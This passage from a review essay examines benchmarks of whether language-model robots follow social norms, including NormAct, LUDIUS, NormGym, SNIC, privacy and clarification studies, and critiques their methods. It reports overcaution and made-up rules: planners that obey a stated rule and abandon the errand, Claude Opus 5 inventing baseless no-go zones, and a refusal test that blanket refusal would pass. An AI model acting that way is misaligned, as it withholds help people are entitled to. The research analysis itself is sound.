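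| Version | Added to the errand | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Nothing | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| General reminder | Act appropriately when asking for directions | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Retrieved norms | Five NormBank entries that a search program matched to the errand, the visible objects and the place | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| Generated hint | A small model's description of the scene and the norm, for example that two people are talking and the robot shouldn't interrupt | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
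| Scene facts | Some people are in conversation, and another person nearby seems available | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| Rule stated | Don't casually interrupt people who are talking | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

Gemini complied almost as often when given the scene facts as when given the rule itself. Giving it the NormBank entries raised its score by only about 3 percentage points compared with no hint.

The comparison favors the scene facts, because people wrote them, and deciding which facts to mention is a large part of the work. The facts for the bedroom errand include advice to consider whether to enter, which nearly gives the norm away. Retrieval was automatic, and nobody checked whether the five entries were relevant to the scene. The most effective addition was a norm that a person had chosen for that errand. NormAct therefore does little to show that written norms are useless to a planner,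 though it gives good reason to doubt that a search program will find the right one.

The generated hints came from NormPredictor, a small vision-language model trained on 1,100 synthetic images. When NormPredictor received the errand without the image, Gemini's rate of doing both fell from 46.0% to 15.8%, so the hints depended on what was in view. But the training images covered the same eleven errands as the test, so the test didn't measure how well NormPredictor handles new errands, which a robot in a real office would meet.

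A correct hint also didn't guarantee a good plan. NormPredictor named the norm correctly in 94% of the bedroom scenes, but Gemini found the ball and respected the norm in only 16% of them. In the conversation scenes, NormPredictor named the norm correctly only 50% of the time, yet Gemini completed the errand and respected the norm in 74% of the scenes. Perhaps a hint that only mentions who is talking and who is free is enough for that errand.

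### Obeying the rule and failing the errand

The conversation scene also shows that stating a rule can interfere with the robot's task. Stating the rule raised the three models' compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which they both complied and asked for directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. With the rule stated, the robot interrupted nobody but got no directions in half the trials.

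The errand about a friend's drinks shows a similar problem. When the prompt stated the rule, no plan took a drink without permission, but in four out of ten trials the robot didn't ask for one either. Across all errands, the share of trials where the plan followed the rule but missed the goal rose from 4.4% without a hint to 13.2% with the rule stated.

Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini assign each failure a single main cause. These are the results as percentages of all trials:

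| Main cause | No hint | General reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooking the norm | 47.3 | 32.8 | 12.5 |
| Trading the norm against the goal | 6.8 | 18.0 | 21.9 |
| All failures, including other causes | 79.7 | 65.5 | 49.4 |

Trading includes cases where the planner breaks the norm to finish the errand and cases where it drops the errand to respect the norm. The shift is partly due to labeling, because a model can hardly overlook a rule in its prompt, so the classifier has to assign any remaining failure to another cause. The labels are also rough. A researcher who could see the classifier's answers agreed with 97 of the 120 checked. Still, the plain scores point in the same direction.

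In the office kitchen, a rule against handing over colleagues' mugs could therefore leave the robot doing nothing, even though it could wash the dirty mug for the person who asked for one.

### A household that states its rules

*LUDIUS* reports much higher scores. Each of its six editions simulates a week. Three follow an older couple, an engaged couple and two roommates, and the other three focus on competing requests, safety and norms. An episode counts as a success only if the robot meets every requirement, which usually means completing a task as well as behaving properly.

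GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 83.5% of the 750 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 82.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 80.3%, and GPT-4o, from 2024, in 24.3%. The episodes test 15 social skills, including remembering how someone takes their coffee and comforting a person after a failed interview, so most of them are not about norms.

The norms edition most closely matches NormAct. It follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, with rules such as serving elders before children. Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 87%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 85%. GPT-4o scored 37%.

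In one episode, Emma has an exam in the afternoon and wants something filling to eat. A house rule forbids seaweed soup before an exam, but rice cakes from the ceremony table are a good alternative because Grandma has said that everyone may now share them. The paper describes eight attempts by different models. The robot steered Emma away from the soup in all eight, but in four she never got the rice cakes. Kimi K3, an open model, missed that Grandma had lifted the restriction on the ceremony food, and its robot held the food back. GPT-6 Astra's robot agreed on rice cakes but didn't fetch them.

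The models closely followed the rules they were given, even in a test that reversed those rules, for example by putting children before elders. Seven leading models succeeded in 57 cases under the original rules, and in 56 of those cases under the reversed ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's robot gave an elder an object with both hands under the original rule and with one hand under the reversed rule. The only failure came from Gemini 4 Argon, which kept looking things up in its memory until it ran out of permitted calls, so the failure may be unrelated to the rule.

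Such close obedience reveals little about unstated norms, because a model can follow whichever rule it is given without knowing which one people actually observe. The test also included only episodes that a model had passed under the original rules, and GPT-4o had passed just one.

All five researchers work for LUDO Robotics, and two also work for Krafton, the game company behind the life simulation inZOI. They therefore have a commercial interest in household robots that seem capable, and in training data for them. Their paper reports that an open model's score rose from 26.8% to 52.9% after training on material that included inZOI episodes and other scenes from the test's simulator. The researchers acknowledge that this gain is not evidence of better social reasoning elsewhere. In most household episodes, a program scores the robot by checking where objects ended up or what the robot did,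 which limits the room for bias.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The most obvious difference is that the robot in LUDIUS has the house rules in its prompt all week. The fairer comparison is with NormAct's trials in which the rule was stated, where plans achieved both the goal and the norm 50.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% when it was not. Stating the rule closes nearly half the gap to the roughly 85% that the best models reach in the Seollal edition.

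The prompts also describe the robot differently. In NormAct, the model is "an intelligent agent living in AI Town" responsible for observing the scene and completing the task. In LUDIUS, it is a household robot that behaves like a considerate member of the family. Adding the LUDIUS prompt, along with name labels on people's faces, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average in the three household editions only from 77.4% to 79.5%. That is a small gain for a description that could work as a permanent reminder, since a vague reminder nearly doubled compliance in NormAct. The description might matter more in a home without written rules.

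Other software around the model made a much larger difference. With a bare interface, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 46.2% in those editions, and it often wrote the robot's reply as plain text that nobody could hear. Better-organized tools raised the average to 67.0%, largely by fixing this problem. A searchable memory of earlier conversations raised it to 77.4%. That memory also contains examples of good behavior, because each episode starts from a history in which the robot has always done the right thing. The planners in NormAct had no such history.

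The models in LUDIUS are also newer, and no model appears in both studies. A newer model might do much better in NormAct, but the published results don't show how much better. To find out, someone would have to test the same model in both, or run LUDIUS without the house rules.

Some LUDIUS episodes resemble the situation in NormAct because nobody asks the robot to do anything. In one, Arthur says he has his towel and is going to wash, but he is holding the blue one. The robot learned earlier in the week that Margaret keeps that towel for guests, so it should tell him. In the eight attempts the paper describes, four robots told him and the other four let him go or wished him well. In another episode, the doorbell rang and the six strongest models all sent the robot to the door, though the expected help was to turn off Arthur's television so that he could answer. Most of them also had the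 robot bring Emily a cup while she was reading, which counted as an interruption. Even when the models had memory, rules and a considerate role, knowing when to step in remained one of their weaker skills.

### Learning a rule from other people's reactions

If nobody thinks to write a house rule into the prompt, the robot has to work it out from how people behave. *NormGym* tests this with arbitrary rules, so no model could know them in advance. In one simulated community, everyone must leave by the left door, and in another, nobody may move on a turn divisible by three.

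The model controls a newcomer in a café drawn as a grid. A red X appears on anyone who breaks a hidden rule, including the newcomer. After 200 steps, the researchers freeze the model's written guess about the rule and give the model new tasks in which the shortest route would break the rule.

Claude Opus 5 finished these tasks without a violation 55.3% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the rule, its score rose to 90.7%. Human volunteers reached 88.0%, but this figure uses the best performance on each of 25 rules, so an average person would score lower.

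In NormGym, the models had trouble learning the rule but little trouble acting on it, whereas in NormAct many plans failed even with the rule in the prompt. One likely reason is that NormGym pushes the model to think about the rule, while a robot fetching a mop has no such incentive. NormGym's prompt sets the penalty for a violation at twice the reward for completing a goal, and while the model is learning, it has to write down its current guess about the rule at every step.

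The models learned most from their own violations, less from other people's, and almost nothing from watching people comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once wrongly inferred that members of different groups had to stay apart. It saw other characters break this imaginary rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped the rule only after it received a penalty itself. Most of the volunteers reported that they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. In the office kitchen, a robot run by one of these models would learn more from being told off for taking Tom's mug than from seeing Tom scold a colleague for taking it.

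Models also invented rules. After Claude Opus 5 had observed a community, 43% of the rules in its final guesses had no basis in the community's real rules, and these were often about areas to avoid. In one case it correctly described how people lined up, but added an exit route and several no-go zones. People in an office might not notice such a mistake for a long time, because a robot that needlessly avoids half the kitchen isn't breaking any norm.

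The most effective training raised a small open model's score from zero to 13.7% on rules held back for testing.

### The gift under the desk

Privacy norms are especially likely to go unstated, since mentioning a secret can give it away. Shen, Li and Li (2025), in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, wrote more than 400 scenarios about privacy in homes, offices and other places. In one type, somebody hides a gift near a desk while the robot overhears muffled talk of a surprise party. The robot is then asked to move everything on the desk somewhere else. In a good plan, the robot moves the other things and leaves the gift where it is.

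In scenarios where privacy conflicted with the task, the worst-performing model put the task first 86% of the time. Other scenarios varied the surroundings, so that cleaning a room was fine when it was empty but inappropriate during a private meeting. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the most appropriate of three actions in 59% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. Letting models reason at length before answering often made them worse.

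All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are out of date, but the contrast with an older test is still useful. On that privacy test, which was based purely on conversation, Gemini and GPT-5 models leaked no secrets. They did much worse when respecting a secret meant leaving a box where it was.

Shen and colleagues also included emergencies in which privacy should give way. If the robot hears a cry for help and sees erratic movement behind a neighbor's window, it should alert somebody. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku got the priority wrong more than 15% of the time. A developer therefore can't fix the first problem by telling the robot not to interfere in other people's private affairs.

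The model receives the scenarios as text, such as a description of a person placing a gift box under a desk. A robot with a camera would face a harder task because it would have to notice these details itself. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (2026) studies the question in a simulator with images and sound. The newer results suggest that the difficulty remains. Without a hint, NormAct's planners almost never stayed out of the bedroom. In LUDIUS, the skill that covers residents' secrets and what to tell strangers was among the three weakest, with average pass rates of 63% to 68%.

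### What simulation leaves untested

No robot moved in any of these studies. NormAct's planners choose "take object" from a menu without having to grasp anything, and the objects in their images are already numbered. LUDIUS supplies the names of speakers and of people whose faces are in view. A real robot could choose the right mug but knock over someone else's on the way, and it could fail to recognize the people around it.

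Response time also matters less in a simulator. The clock in LUDIUS stops while the model runs, so a robot can consult its memory and compare options without keeping a resident waiting. In a real kitchen, a ten-second silence after a simple request is a little rude, and the person may have picked up a mug without help by then.

Mistakes have no lasting effect in LUDIUS or NormAct. Every LUDIUS episode begins from the same history of correct behavior, and NormAct's errands are too short for later consequences. In real life, if a robot gave away Tom's mug, Tom would be warier of it the next day and might forbid it to touch anything on the counter.

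The people are simulated as well. In LUDIUS, another language model chooses most of the residents' behavior from reactions the designers approved in advance. In *NormGym*, disapproval is immediate, public and always accurate. Real colleagues often let a small offense pass, complain to somebody else or get annoyed about something the robot didn't do. A robot that learns mainly from the penalties it receives could keep breaking a norm for weeks if everyone in the office is too polite to object.

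## Can models use norms to work out what a person is asking for?

People often leave details out of requests because they can rely on norms the listener also knows. For example, "pass me the mug" can mean a clean mug when the speaker is serving coffee and a dirty one when the speaker is washing up. Reference resolution is the linguistic term for working out which object or person an expression refers to. Abrams and colleagues call it norm-based reference resolution when it requires a social norm.

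The listener infers what the speaker means from what the speaker ought to do. Several mugs fit the request, so the listener considers what the speaker is doing, recalls what people should do with mugs during that activity, and assumes that the speaker wants to do the same. That assumption can be wrong even if the listener knows the norm perfectly. For example, a waiter serving customers may want the dirty mug to show the manager that the dishwasher didn't clean it properly.

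### How people choose

*Social Norms Guide Reference Resolution* (Abrams and Scheutz, 2022) tested whether the setting changes what people take a request to mean. Fifty people in the United States read eight short scenes, arranged in pairs that shared the same two objects the request could refer to. In one pair, the first scene has a shoe and a spoon on a dining room table just before dinner. Someone says "remove it," and someone else removes the shoe. In the other scene, the same objects are on a worktable in a leather shop, and an employee removes the spoon.

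Fifty participants judged whether the person had chosen the right object. Forty-eight agreed about the shoe and 41 about the spoon. All 50 agreed about taking the back seat of a taxi, while only 36, the fewest for any choice, agreed about picking up a magazine instead of a toothbrush in a bookstore. Some of those who disagreed explained that the toothbrush was the object that didn't belong there, so they were applying a different norm from the expected one.

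The yes-or-no format probably made agreement look stronger than it was. Someone who found both objects plausible could answer yes, and the researchers never showed the person in the scene taking the other object. They chose this format because, in pilot tests, people who had to name the object themselves often named the one they would have taken rather than the one the person in the scene would have taken.

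In a stronger test two years later, Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz (2024), in *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution*, had 54 people click on a mug in a picture. In the same kitchen picture, 81% chose a dirty mug when the man was cleaning, and 89% chose a clean one when he was cooking. In a café scene, 98% expected a customer to take his own mug, but 89% expected him to grab his companion's mug when it was about to fall off the table.

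### Testing each mug against the rules

The same team built this reasoning into a robot. When somebody says "hand me the mug," its software goes through these steps:

1. A parser turns the sentence into a logical form, in which an action applies to an unknown object that is a mug.
2. A second component classifies the sentence as an instruction.
3. The robot lists the known objects that fit, in this case a clean mug and a dirty one.
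4. A program written in Prolog, a language for logical rules, checks each candidate. One rule prohibits bringing dirty items while serving at a dining table, so the program removes the dirty mug from the list.
5. The robot takes "the mug" to mean the one that is left, and plans how to pick it up.

If the activity is cleaning, that prohibition doesn't apply, and a rule about cleaning dirty items picks out the other mug. Rules can also have exceptions. The rule against touching other people's belongings applies only when the object poses no danger, so the robot may move someone's hot coffee away from the edge of the table.

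Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz demonstrated the system on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which picked different mugs in response to the same command. They reported no success rate and told the robot in advance whether it was cooking or cleaning. A robot in a real kitchen would have to recognize the activity from clues such as a running tap. The robot also can't use the rules to choose between two clean mugs.

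For comparison, the researchers described similar scenes to GPT-3, which chose the clean mug both for serving and for cleaning. GPT-3 is long outdated, but a preference for clean objects regardless of the task could also explain some of the results from later models.

### Nine thousand requests

Abrams and colleagues created SNIC (Situated Norms in Context) to test more models on far more requests. They began with 120 handwritten scenes, each with a task, an ambiguous instruction and five to seven objects. In one, a robot is helping someone cook and hears "hand me the spatula." Two of the three spatulas are dirty, and the clean one belongs to the speaker.

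The researchers showed 210 people six scenes each and asked which object the speaker meant, allowing more than one answer. Of the 120 scenes, they kept the 51 in which the object they expected came first or tied for first. If they dropped the other 69 only for failing this test, people had favored a different object in each of those.

A program turned the 51 scenes into 9,000 by varying the objects and settings, with 1,000 scenes for each of seven norms and two conflicts between norms. Each new scene inherited its correct answer from the original, and no people checked the new scenes. These are people's answers for the 51 originals:

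| Norm or conflict | Scenes | Expected object alone (%) | Expected object and others (%) | Only other objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve with clean kitchen items | 16 | 58.6 | 33.1 | 8.3 |
| When cleaning, clean what is dirty | 10 | 48.9 | 34.1 | 17.0 |
| Cook with clean tools | 6 | 57.9 | 24.6 | 17.5 |
| Don't serve with decorative items | 2 | 52.9 | 29.4 | 17.6 |
| Don't clean what someone is using | 2 | 64.7 | 23.5 | 11.8 |
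| When cleaning, deal with hazards first | 4 | 37.1 | 42.9 | 20.0 |
| In general, deal with hazards first | 3 | 41.4 | 34.5 | 24.1 |
| Conflict: when tidying, hazards before dirty items | 3 | 37.0 | 44.4 | 18.5 |
| Conflict: in a library, dirty items on the floor before books | 5 | 31.1 | 40.0 | 28.9 |

None of the nine categories is about ownership, so SNIC can't show whether a model would leave Tom's mug alone.

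The researchers gave twelve models the generated scenes in three forms. The first was a plain description. The second added a translation into logic, which numbered the objects and listed their properties to remove any doubt about what was in the scene. The third added the list of norms to both. Eleven of the models also answered the 51 original scenes from the description alone. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and the numbers in the open models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

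| Model | Description | With logic | With logic and norms | Original scenes, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.98 | 59.62 | 99.60 | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.58 | 51.41 | 93.57 | 45.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.78 | 45.05 | 80.35 | 45.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 54.06 | 43.35 | 67.66 | 68.67 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 43.38 | 45.17 | 69.92 | 47.05 |
| Phi-3 14B | 53.61 | 51.54 | 77.12 | 58.84 |
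| Phi-3 3.8B | 40.60 | 37.56 | 70.86 | 52.94 |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 53.95 | 38.73 | 54.36 | 52.94 |
| Llama-3 8B | 41.53 | 46.56 | 75.53 | 54.90 |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.71 | 12.01 | 26.60 | 66.66 |
| Granite-3 8B | 47.76 | 46.06 | 69.98 | 39.21 |
| Granite-3 2B | 27.52 | 46.65 | 60.66 | 52.49 |

On the generated scenes, these rows average 45.0% for the description, 43.6% with logic and 70.5% with logic and norms. The paper's text gives slightly different averages for the first two, 44.22% and 44.08%. The logical translation made little difference on average, though the smallest Llama model scored much lower with it and the smallest Granite model scored higher. Listing the norms greatly improved most models' scores, and GPT-4.1 then got almost everything right.

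### Do the models lack the norms?

Abrams and colleagues conclude that language models don't have strong knowledge of implicit social norms but can follow norms once they receive them. The results for GPT-4.1 strongly support the claim that models can follow norms they are given. The conclusion that they lack strong knowledge of implicit norms doesn't follow from the experiment, because the list of norms contained the rules that determined the correct answers.

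A model's score could rise because the list supplied a norm the model lacked, prompted it to apply one it had already learned, or showed which of several sensible norms the test rewarded. One participant, for example, assumed that a tidying task in a library was about putting books away, and chose the dictionary but left the notebooks alone so as not to bother the students. That answer is considerate, but it would be wrong in a scene built on the list's library rule, which gives dirty items on the floor priority over books.

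SNIC doesn't include direct questions, such as whether one should serve coffee in a dirty mug, which would be the simplest way to test for missing knowledge. It also has no version with a vague reminder to behave appropriately. In the planning tests by Zhao and colleagues, such a reminder raised compliance without stating any rule. The low scores without the list are therefore better evidence that these models had trouble recognizing which norm the test called for than that they didn't know the norms.

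Models that did well on cooking with clean tools tended to do badly when a hazard should have taken priority over dirty items. The researchers attribute this to a weak grasp of which norms matter more. But a habit of picking clean objects would produce the same pattern, since it gives the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second. With only twelve models, the correlation may also be partly due to chance.

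Abrams and colleagues published SNIC in March 2026, but all the models they tested date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the scores don't measure current models. Ten of the twelve are small open models, which the researchers ran in a compressed form that may have lowered their accuracy. Nobody appears to have published SNIC results for newer models.

### What a fair human score would need

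Across the 51 original scenes, 230 of the 460 human answers (50%) picked the expected object alone, 34% picked it along with other objects, and 16% left it out. The researchers had kept these scenes because people tended to favor the expected object, yet people score 50% if only answers that pick it alone count as correct. GPT-4.1 scored 57% on the generated scenes without the norms. If that score showed that the model lacks norm knowledge, the human score would imply that people lack it too.

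People scored 84% if any answer that includes the expected object counts as correct. If they had been forced to choose a single object, their score would probably have been somewhere between the two figures. For instance, it would have been 67% if everyone who picked several objects had picked two and then chosen between them at random. None of these figures can be compared directly with the models' scores on the 9,000 generated scenes.

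The researchers used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement beyond chance. It was highest for serving with clean items, at 0.215, fell to −0.113 for decorative items, and was close to zero or negative for most norms. These values are hard to interpret because kappa can be negative even when most people agree. The researchers coded each answer as 1 if the person selected the expected object and 0 otherwise. Suppose nine people answer every scene and eight of them select the expected object each time. Two people drawn at random from the same scene then agree 77.8% of the time. Because nearly all answers are 1, the agreement expected by chance is 80.2%, so kappa is (0.778 − 0.802) / (1 − 0.802), or about −0.125. The percentages in the table are therefore a better guide to how much people agreed.

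A fair human baseline would need new participants, since the original ones helped select the scenes. They would be given the same instructions as the models and choose a single object for each scene in a random sample of the generated scenes. Each scene would also need more than the original nine or ten answers, because with so few answers and up to seven objects, one person's answer can change which object is chosen most often.

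Half of the new participants should also receive the list of norms. If their scores jumped as the models' did, the list would mainly be clarifying what the test required. If people did equally well without the list but models did worse, the conclusion that the models lack norm knowledge would be much more convincing. Even then, the models might have the knowledge but fail to recognize where it applies.

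### Choosing or asking

Abrams and colleagues left out questions to the speaker to test what models infer from the scene alone. A working robot can often ask, and Abrams and Scheutz recommended in 2022 that a robot do so when it is uncertain about the setting.

Whether a robot should ask for clarification depends on how likely a mistake is and how much it matters. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) assigns a penalty to each combination of request and response. Acting on an ambiguous request has a penalty of 5, and asking an unnecessary question has a penalty of 1. Acting on a clear request or asking about an ambiguous one has no penalty. If p is the probability that the request is clear, the expected penalty is 5 × (1 − p) for acting and p for asking, so acting has the lower expected penalty when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. These penalties express a preference and aren't measurements. If the request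 is for a mug, the person can correct a mistake by saying "the other one," so the penalty for a mistake might be only 2, and the robot should then act whenever p is above 2/3.

Derner tested this approach on written instructions with three small models from late 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B. The models sorted household requests into clear, ambiguous, impossible and unsafe with 82% to 95% accuracy, based on the majority of ten answers. This suggests that even small current models can often tell when they need to ask a clarifying question, though the study did not test whether they can use norms to work out what a person is referring to.

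The full system, which combined the ten answers with the model's ratings of ambiguity and risk, had an average penalty of 0.28 per request, compared with 0.83 for simply asking the model what to do. But it carried out only 72% of the clear requests at once, against 92% with the simple prompt, so a person who makes only clear requests would find the full system more annoying.

In *AmbiK*, a collection of 1,000 ambiguous kitchen tasks, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) expect a robot to ask about personal preferences, such as whether to pour coffee into a ceramic mug or a glass one. They want it to ask sparingly when common sense or safety knowledge should settle the matter. It shouldn't ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, because people who want them unwashed would be expected to say so. On this view, a robot should usually work out for itself whether a person wants a clean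 or a dirty mug, and ask only if two mugs would do equally well and the choice might matter to the person.

People rarely ask which object someone means. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which one person told another what to build in the video game Minecraft. The conversations contained 182 clarification questions, but only one was near an ambiguous reference. Builders usually acted and fixed any mistakes afterward. Many of the ambiguities were also harmless, such as "that" in "that's perfect." Language models asked about ambiguous references more often than people did, but asked about the task less often. Guessing is reasonable in Minecraft, where a wrong block takes a second to remove, but less so for a robot about to pour coffee into a dirty mug.

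Robot designers have made different choices about when a robot should ask for clarification. *CIRRA* (2026) describes a household robot that asks whenever an action or its location is underspecified, and offers a short list of possible answers. The robot in *Take That for Me* (2025) first tries to infer the object and asks only if that fails, which suits the mug example better. This approach depends on the robot noticing that it has failed. Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues warn in *CLARA* (2026) that vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they understand ambiguous instructions.

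The wording of the question also matters. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, point out that hard questions can bring wrong or uncertain replies, which lead to more questions. Their robot therefore considers both how easy a question is to answer and how much the answer would narrow down the options. In the office kitchen, "Are you washing up?" is easy to answer and often more useful than "Which mug?" If the answer is yes, the robot also knows which plates and spoons to pass next.

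## Do robots that speak through language models follow the norms of conversation?

Asking "Are you washing up?" helps only if the robot asks briefly, waits until the person isn't talking, and then hears the answer. Conversation has its own social norms, including Paul Grice's four maxims, which are to say enough and no more (quantity), say what is true (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). People also take turns, adjust their politeness to the relationship, repair misunderstandings and answer quickly. Skantze and Irfan (2025) point out in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* that the gap between two people's turns can be as short as 0.2 seconds.

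Most talking robots use a chain of programs. A turn detector estimates when the person has finished speaking, speech recognition converts the sound to text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud. Any knowledge of norms is mainly in the language model, but every program in the chain can cause the robot to break one.

| Norm | Where it can break | Example in the office kitchen |
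|---|---|---|
| Say enough and no more | Language model | Someone asks for tea and gets a list of every drink |
| Be truthful | Language model | The robot reports milk in a fridge it hasn't looked into |
| Be relevant | Speech recognition | "Mug" becomes "rug", and the reply is about carpets |
| Be clear | Language model or voice | A question has four clauses, or the voice stresses the wrong word |
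| Take turns | Turn detector | A pause for thought counts as the end of a sentence |
| Answer in time | All parts, since their delays add up | Three seconds of silence follow a greeting |
| Match politeness to the relationship | Language model or voice | A friend's small request gets a formal lecture |
| Repair misunderstandings | Microphone or speech recognition | The person's correction never reaches the model |

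### A question about milk

Suppose Priya asks the office robot, "Is there any milk ... that isn't Tom's?" and pauses for 1.2 seconds after "milk". Like the conventional system that Skantze and Irfan used for comparison, the robot waits for one second of silence, then takes about half a second to write a reply and another second to produce the sound.

1. One second after "milk", the turn detector registers the end of Priya's turn. The model receives "Is there any milk?"
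2. Priya resumes 0.2 seconds later and finishes her question a second after that.
3. The model has a list of what is in the fridge and replies that there is a carton in the door. For the question it received, this is true, relevant, short and clear.
4. The voice starts 0.3 seconds after Priya stops talking, so she takes the reply as an answer to her whole question. The carton is Tom's.
5. She says "Not Tom's?" while the robot is still speaking. If the robot switches off its microphone when it talks, she has to say it again.

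Priya has good reason to think the robot misled her, but a model with perfect knowledge of norms could have written the same reply. Waiting for two seconds of silence would have let the robot capture the full question, though it would also have delayed every other answer by a second.

### Declining a request

Written tests leave out timing and examine only the choice of words. In *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024) wrote eight scenes in which someone asks a robot for something it should refuse. In one, a student asks the robot supervising an exam for the answer to question 7. In another, a friend at a restaurant asks the robot to order carrot cake for Robin, who hates it. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, now outdated, ranked five ready-made replies to each request. One agreed, one refused without giving a reason, and the other three refused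 by citing the situation, the robot's role or both. Then 100 people each judged one scene. They read about a hypothetical robot and didn't know that a language model had chosen its reply.

GPT-4 ranked agreeing to the request last in seven scenes and second to last in the eighth. Of the 100 people, 81 also thought the robot should refuse, and some of the others felt a robot should obey people whatever they ask. GPT-4's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five replies it ranked were refusals and the researchers included no ordinary requests for comparison. A model that refused everything would have done just as well.

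GPT-4 matched people less well on the reason the robot should give. When the researchers asked whether the robot should mention the situation, its role or both, 36 of 100 people picked the kind of reason in GPT-4's top reply, about what chance would produce. But people also disagreed with each other. Across the scenes, 44 chose both, 33 chose the situation and 23 chose the role.

Of the 57 participants who gave the robot a reason for refusing in their own words, 32 referred to the situation and 12 to the role. GPT-4's preferred reply mentioned the role in seven of the eight scenes. In the carrot cake scene, that reply was that a good friend won't order carrot cake for a friend who hates it. One participant instead had the robot doubt that Robin would enjoy the cake and ask what he might prefer. That version gives only the relevant fact, without lecturing the other friend about friendship.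 Wen and colleagues observed that GPT-4 tended to include all the available information, which is tactless and also breaches the maxim of quantity.

People also changed their approach from scene to scene. When a colleague asked the robot to give its own supervisor more work, most avoided an open refusal, for example by suggesting that the colleague wait until the supervisor was there. In the classroom, they thought the situation mattered more when the robot was the teacher and the role mattered more when it was a student, whereas GPT-4 chose to cite both in each case. Still, all the refusals on GPT-4's list began with "No, I cannot do it", so we can't tell from the study whether GPT-4 would have written something more tactful.

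According to theories of politeness, the wording of a refusal matters because refusing threatens a person's face, the wish to look good and to act freely. But human tact may not suit a robot. Wen and colleagues cite one experiment in which people tended to prefer direct, formal refusals from robots to indirect, informal ones, and another in which people disliked a robot whose harshness didn't fit the seriousness of the request.

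Despite the mismatch in reasons, 80 of the 100 people rated GPT-4's reply appropriate. Their ratings averaged 4.21 out of 5 if they agreed that the robot should refuse and 3.37 if they didn't, while agreement about the reason made little difference. People may simply tolerate a range of reasons, or the robot's reply may have persuaded them. The second possibility worried the researchers, who made four recommendations:

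1. Developers can use language models as a first line of defense for spotting improper requests, though they shouldn't count on them to refuse reliably.
2. GPT-4 may be a poor choice for wording a robot's explanations.
3. Developers shouldn't rely on language models to reason about why an action is inappropriate.
4. They should never present such a system as authoritative or persuasive.

The third recommendation goes beyond the evidence, because a model can prefer an unpopular explanation and still be able to identify what is wrong with the request.

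### Grice's maxims in a prompt

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, gave a GPT-4 agent the four maxims as norms, but mainly to judge what the person says. The agent checks whether an instruction leaves out something essential (quantity), mentions something that doesn't exist (quality), is unrelated to the task (relation) or has several possible meanings (manner). Under a fifth norm, inference, the agent responds to a breach by filling small gaps itself and otherwise offering the person a choice. This is one way to handle the ambiguous requests for objects discussed earlier.

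The person and the agent share a simulated grid of locked doors, keys and gems, and the person wants a particular gem. In one case the person asks for "the red keys". There are three, and two red doors block the way to the gem. The agent with norms flagged the missing number, worked out that the person needed two keys and fetched them. The same agent without norms fetched one. These are the results for 55 instructions, 20 of them clear and 35 faulty in some way:

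| | With norms | Without norms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 95.3% | 74.7% |
| Relevance of replies | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| Clarity of replies | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Average reply length | 228 characters | 401 characters |

With norms, the agent classified 52 of the instructions correctly. Its three mistakes all flagged a clear instruction as incomplete.

The gain in correct actions is large, but it may not be due to Grice's norms. The agent with norms had to name the fault in an instruction before replying, and that extra step could have helped with any sensible set of categories. The difference in length also has a simpler explanation, since the agent with norms wrote part of its reasoning on a separate line, while the other agent, in the published examples, put its reasoning in the reply. The first author rated all the replies alone, and GPT-4 is now outdated.

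Length matters more in a robot's speech than in text on a screen because a listener can't skim. At 150 words a minute, 401 characters take roughly 27 seconds to say and 228 take about 15.

### Replies that go on too long

In one study of small talk, language models were much wordier than people. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024), in *More than Chit-Chat*, had three volunteers type 150 casual conversations with GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2. On a scale from 1 (very concise) to 5 (very wordy), raters who didn't know who had written what gave the models 4.55 and the people 1.23. The models also became wordier by about a tenth of a point with each reply. All three models have since been superseded, and their prompt asked for casual small talk but not for short replies.

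Asking a language model for short replies helps, but doesn't always solve the problem. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) describes a listening robot in a rest home that asked residents long, complicated questions about their experiences. Residents seemed unable to follow, ignored the question and changed the subject. The researchers note that changing the prompt can't guarantee simpler questions, and that a brief invitation to say more might have been enough. *Ain't Misbehavin'* (2024) reports that in a pilot with Haru, a tabletop robot, over half the participants had trouble with slow, repetitive, confusing or overlong replies. Most of them also praised something about the robot, such as its empathy or helpfulness.

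A better model could fix overlong replies, because the model has all the information it needs to write a shorter one. Interruptions are different.

### Knowing when to speak

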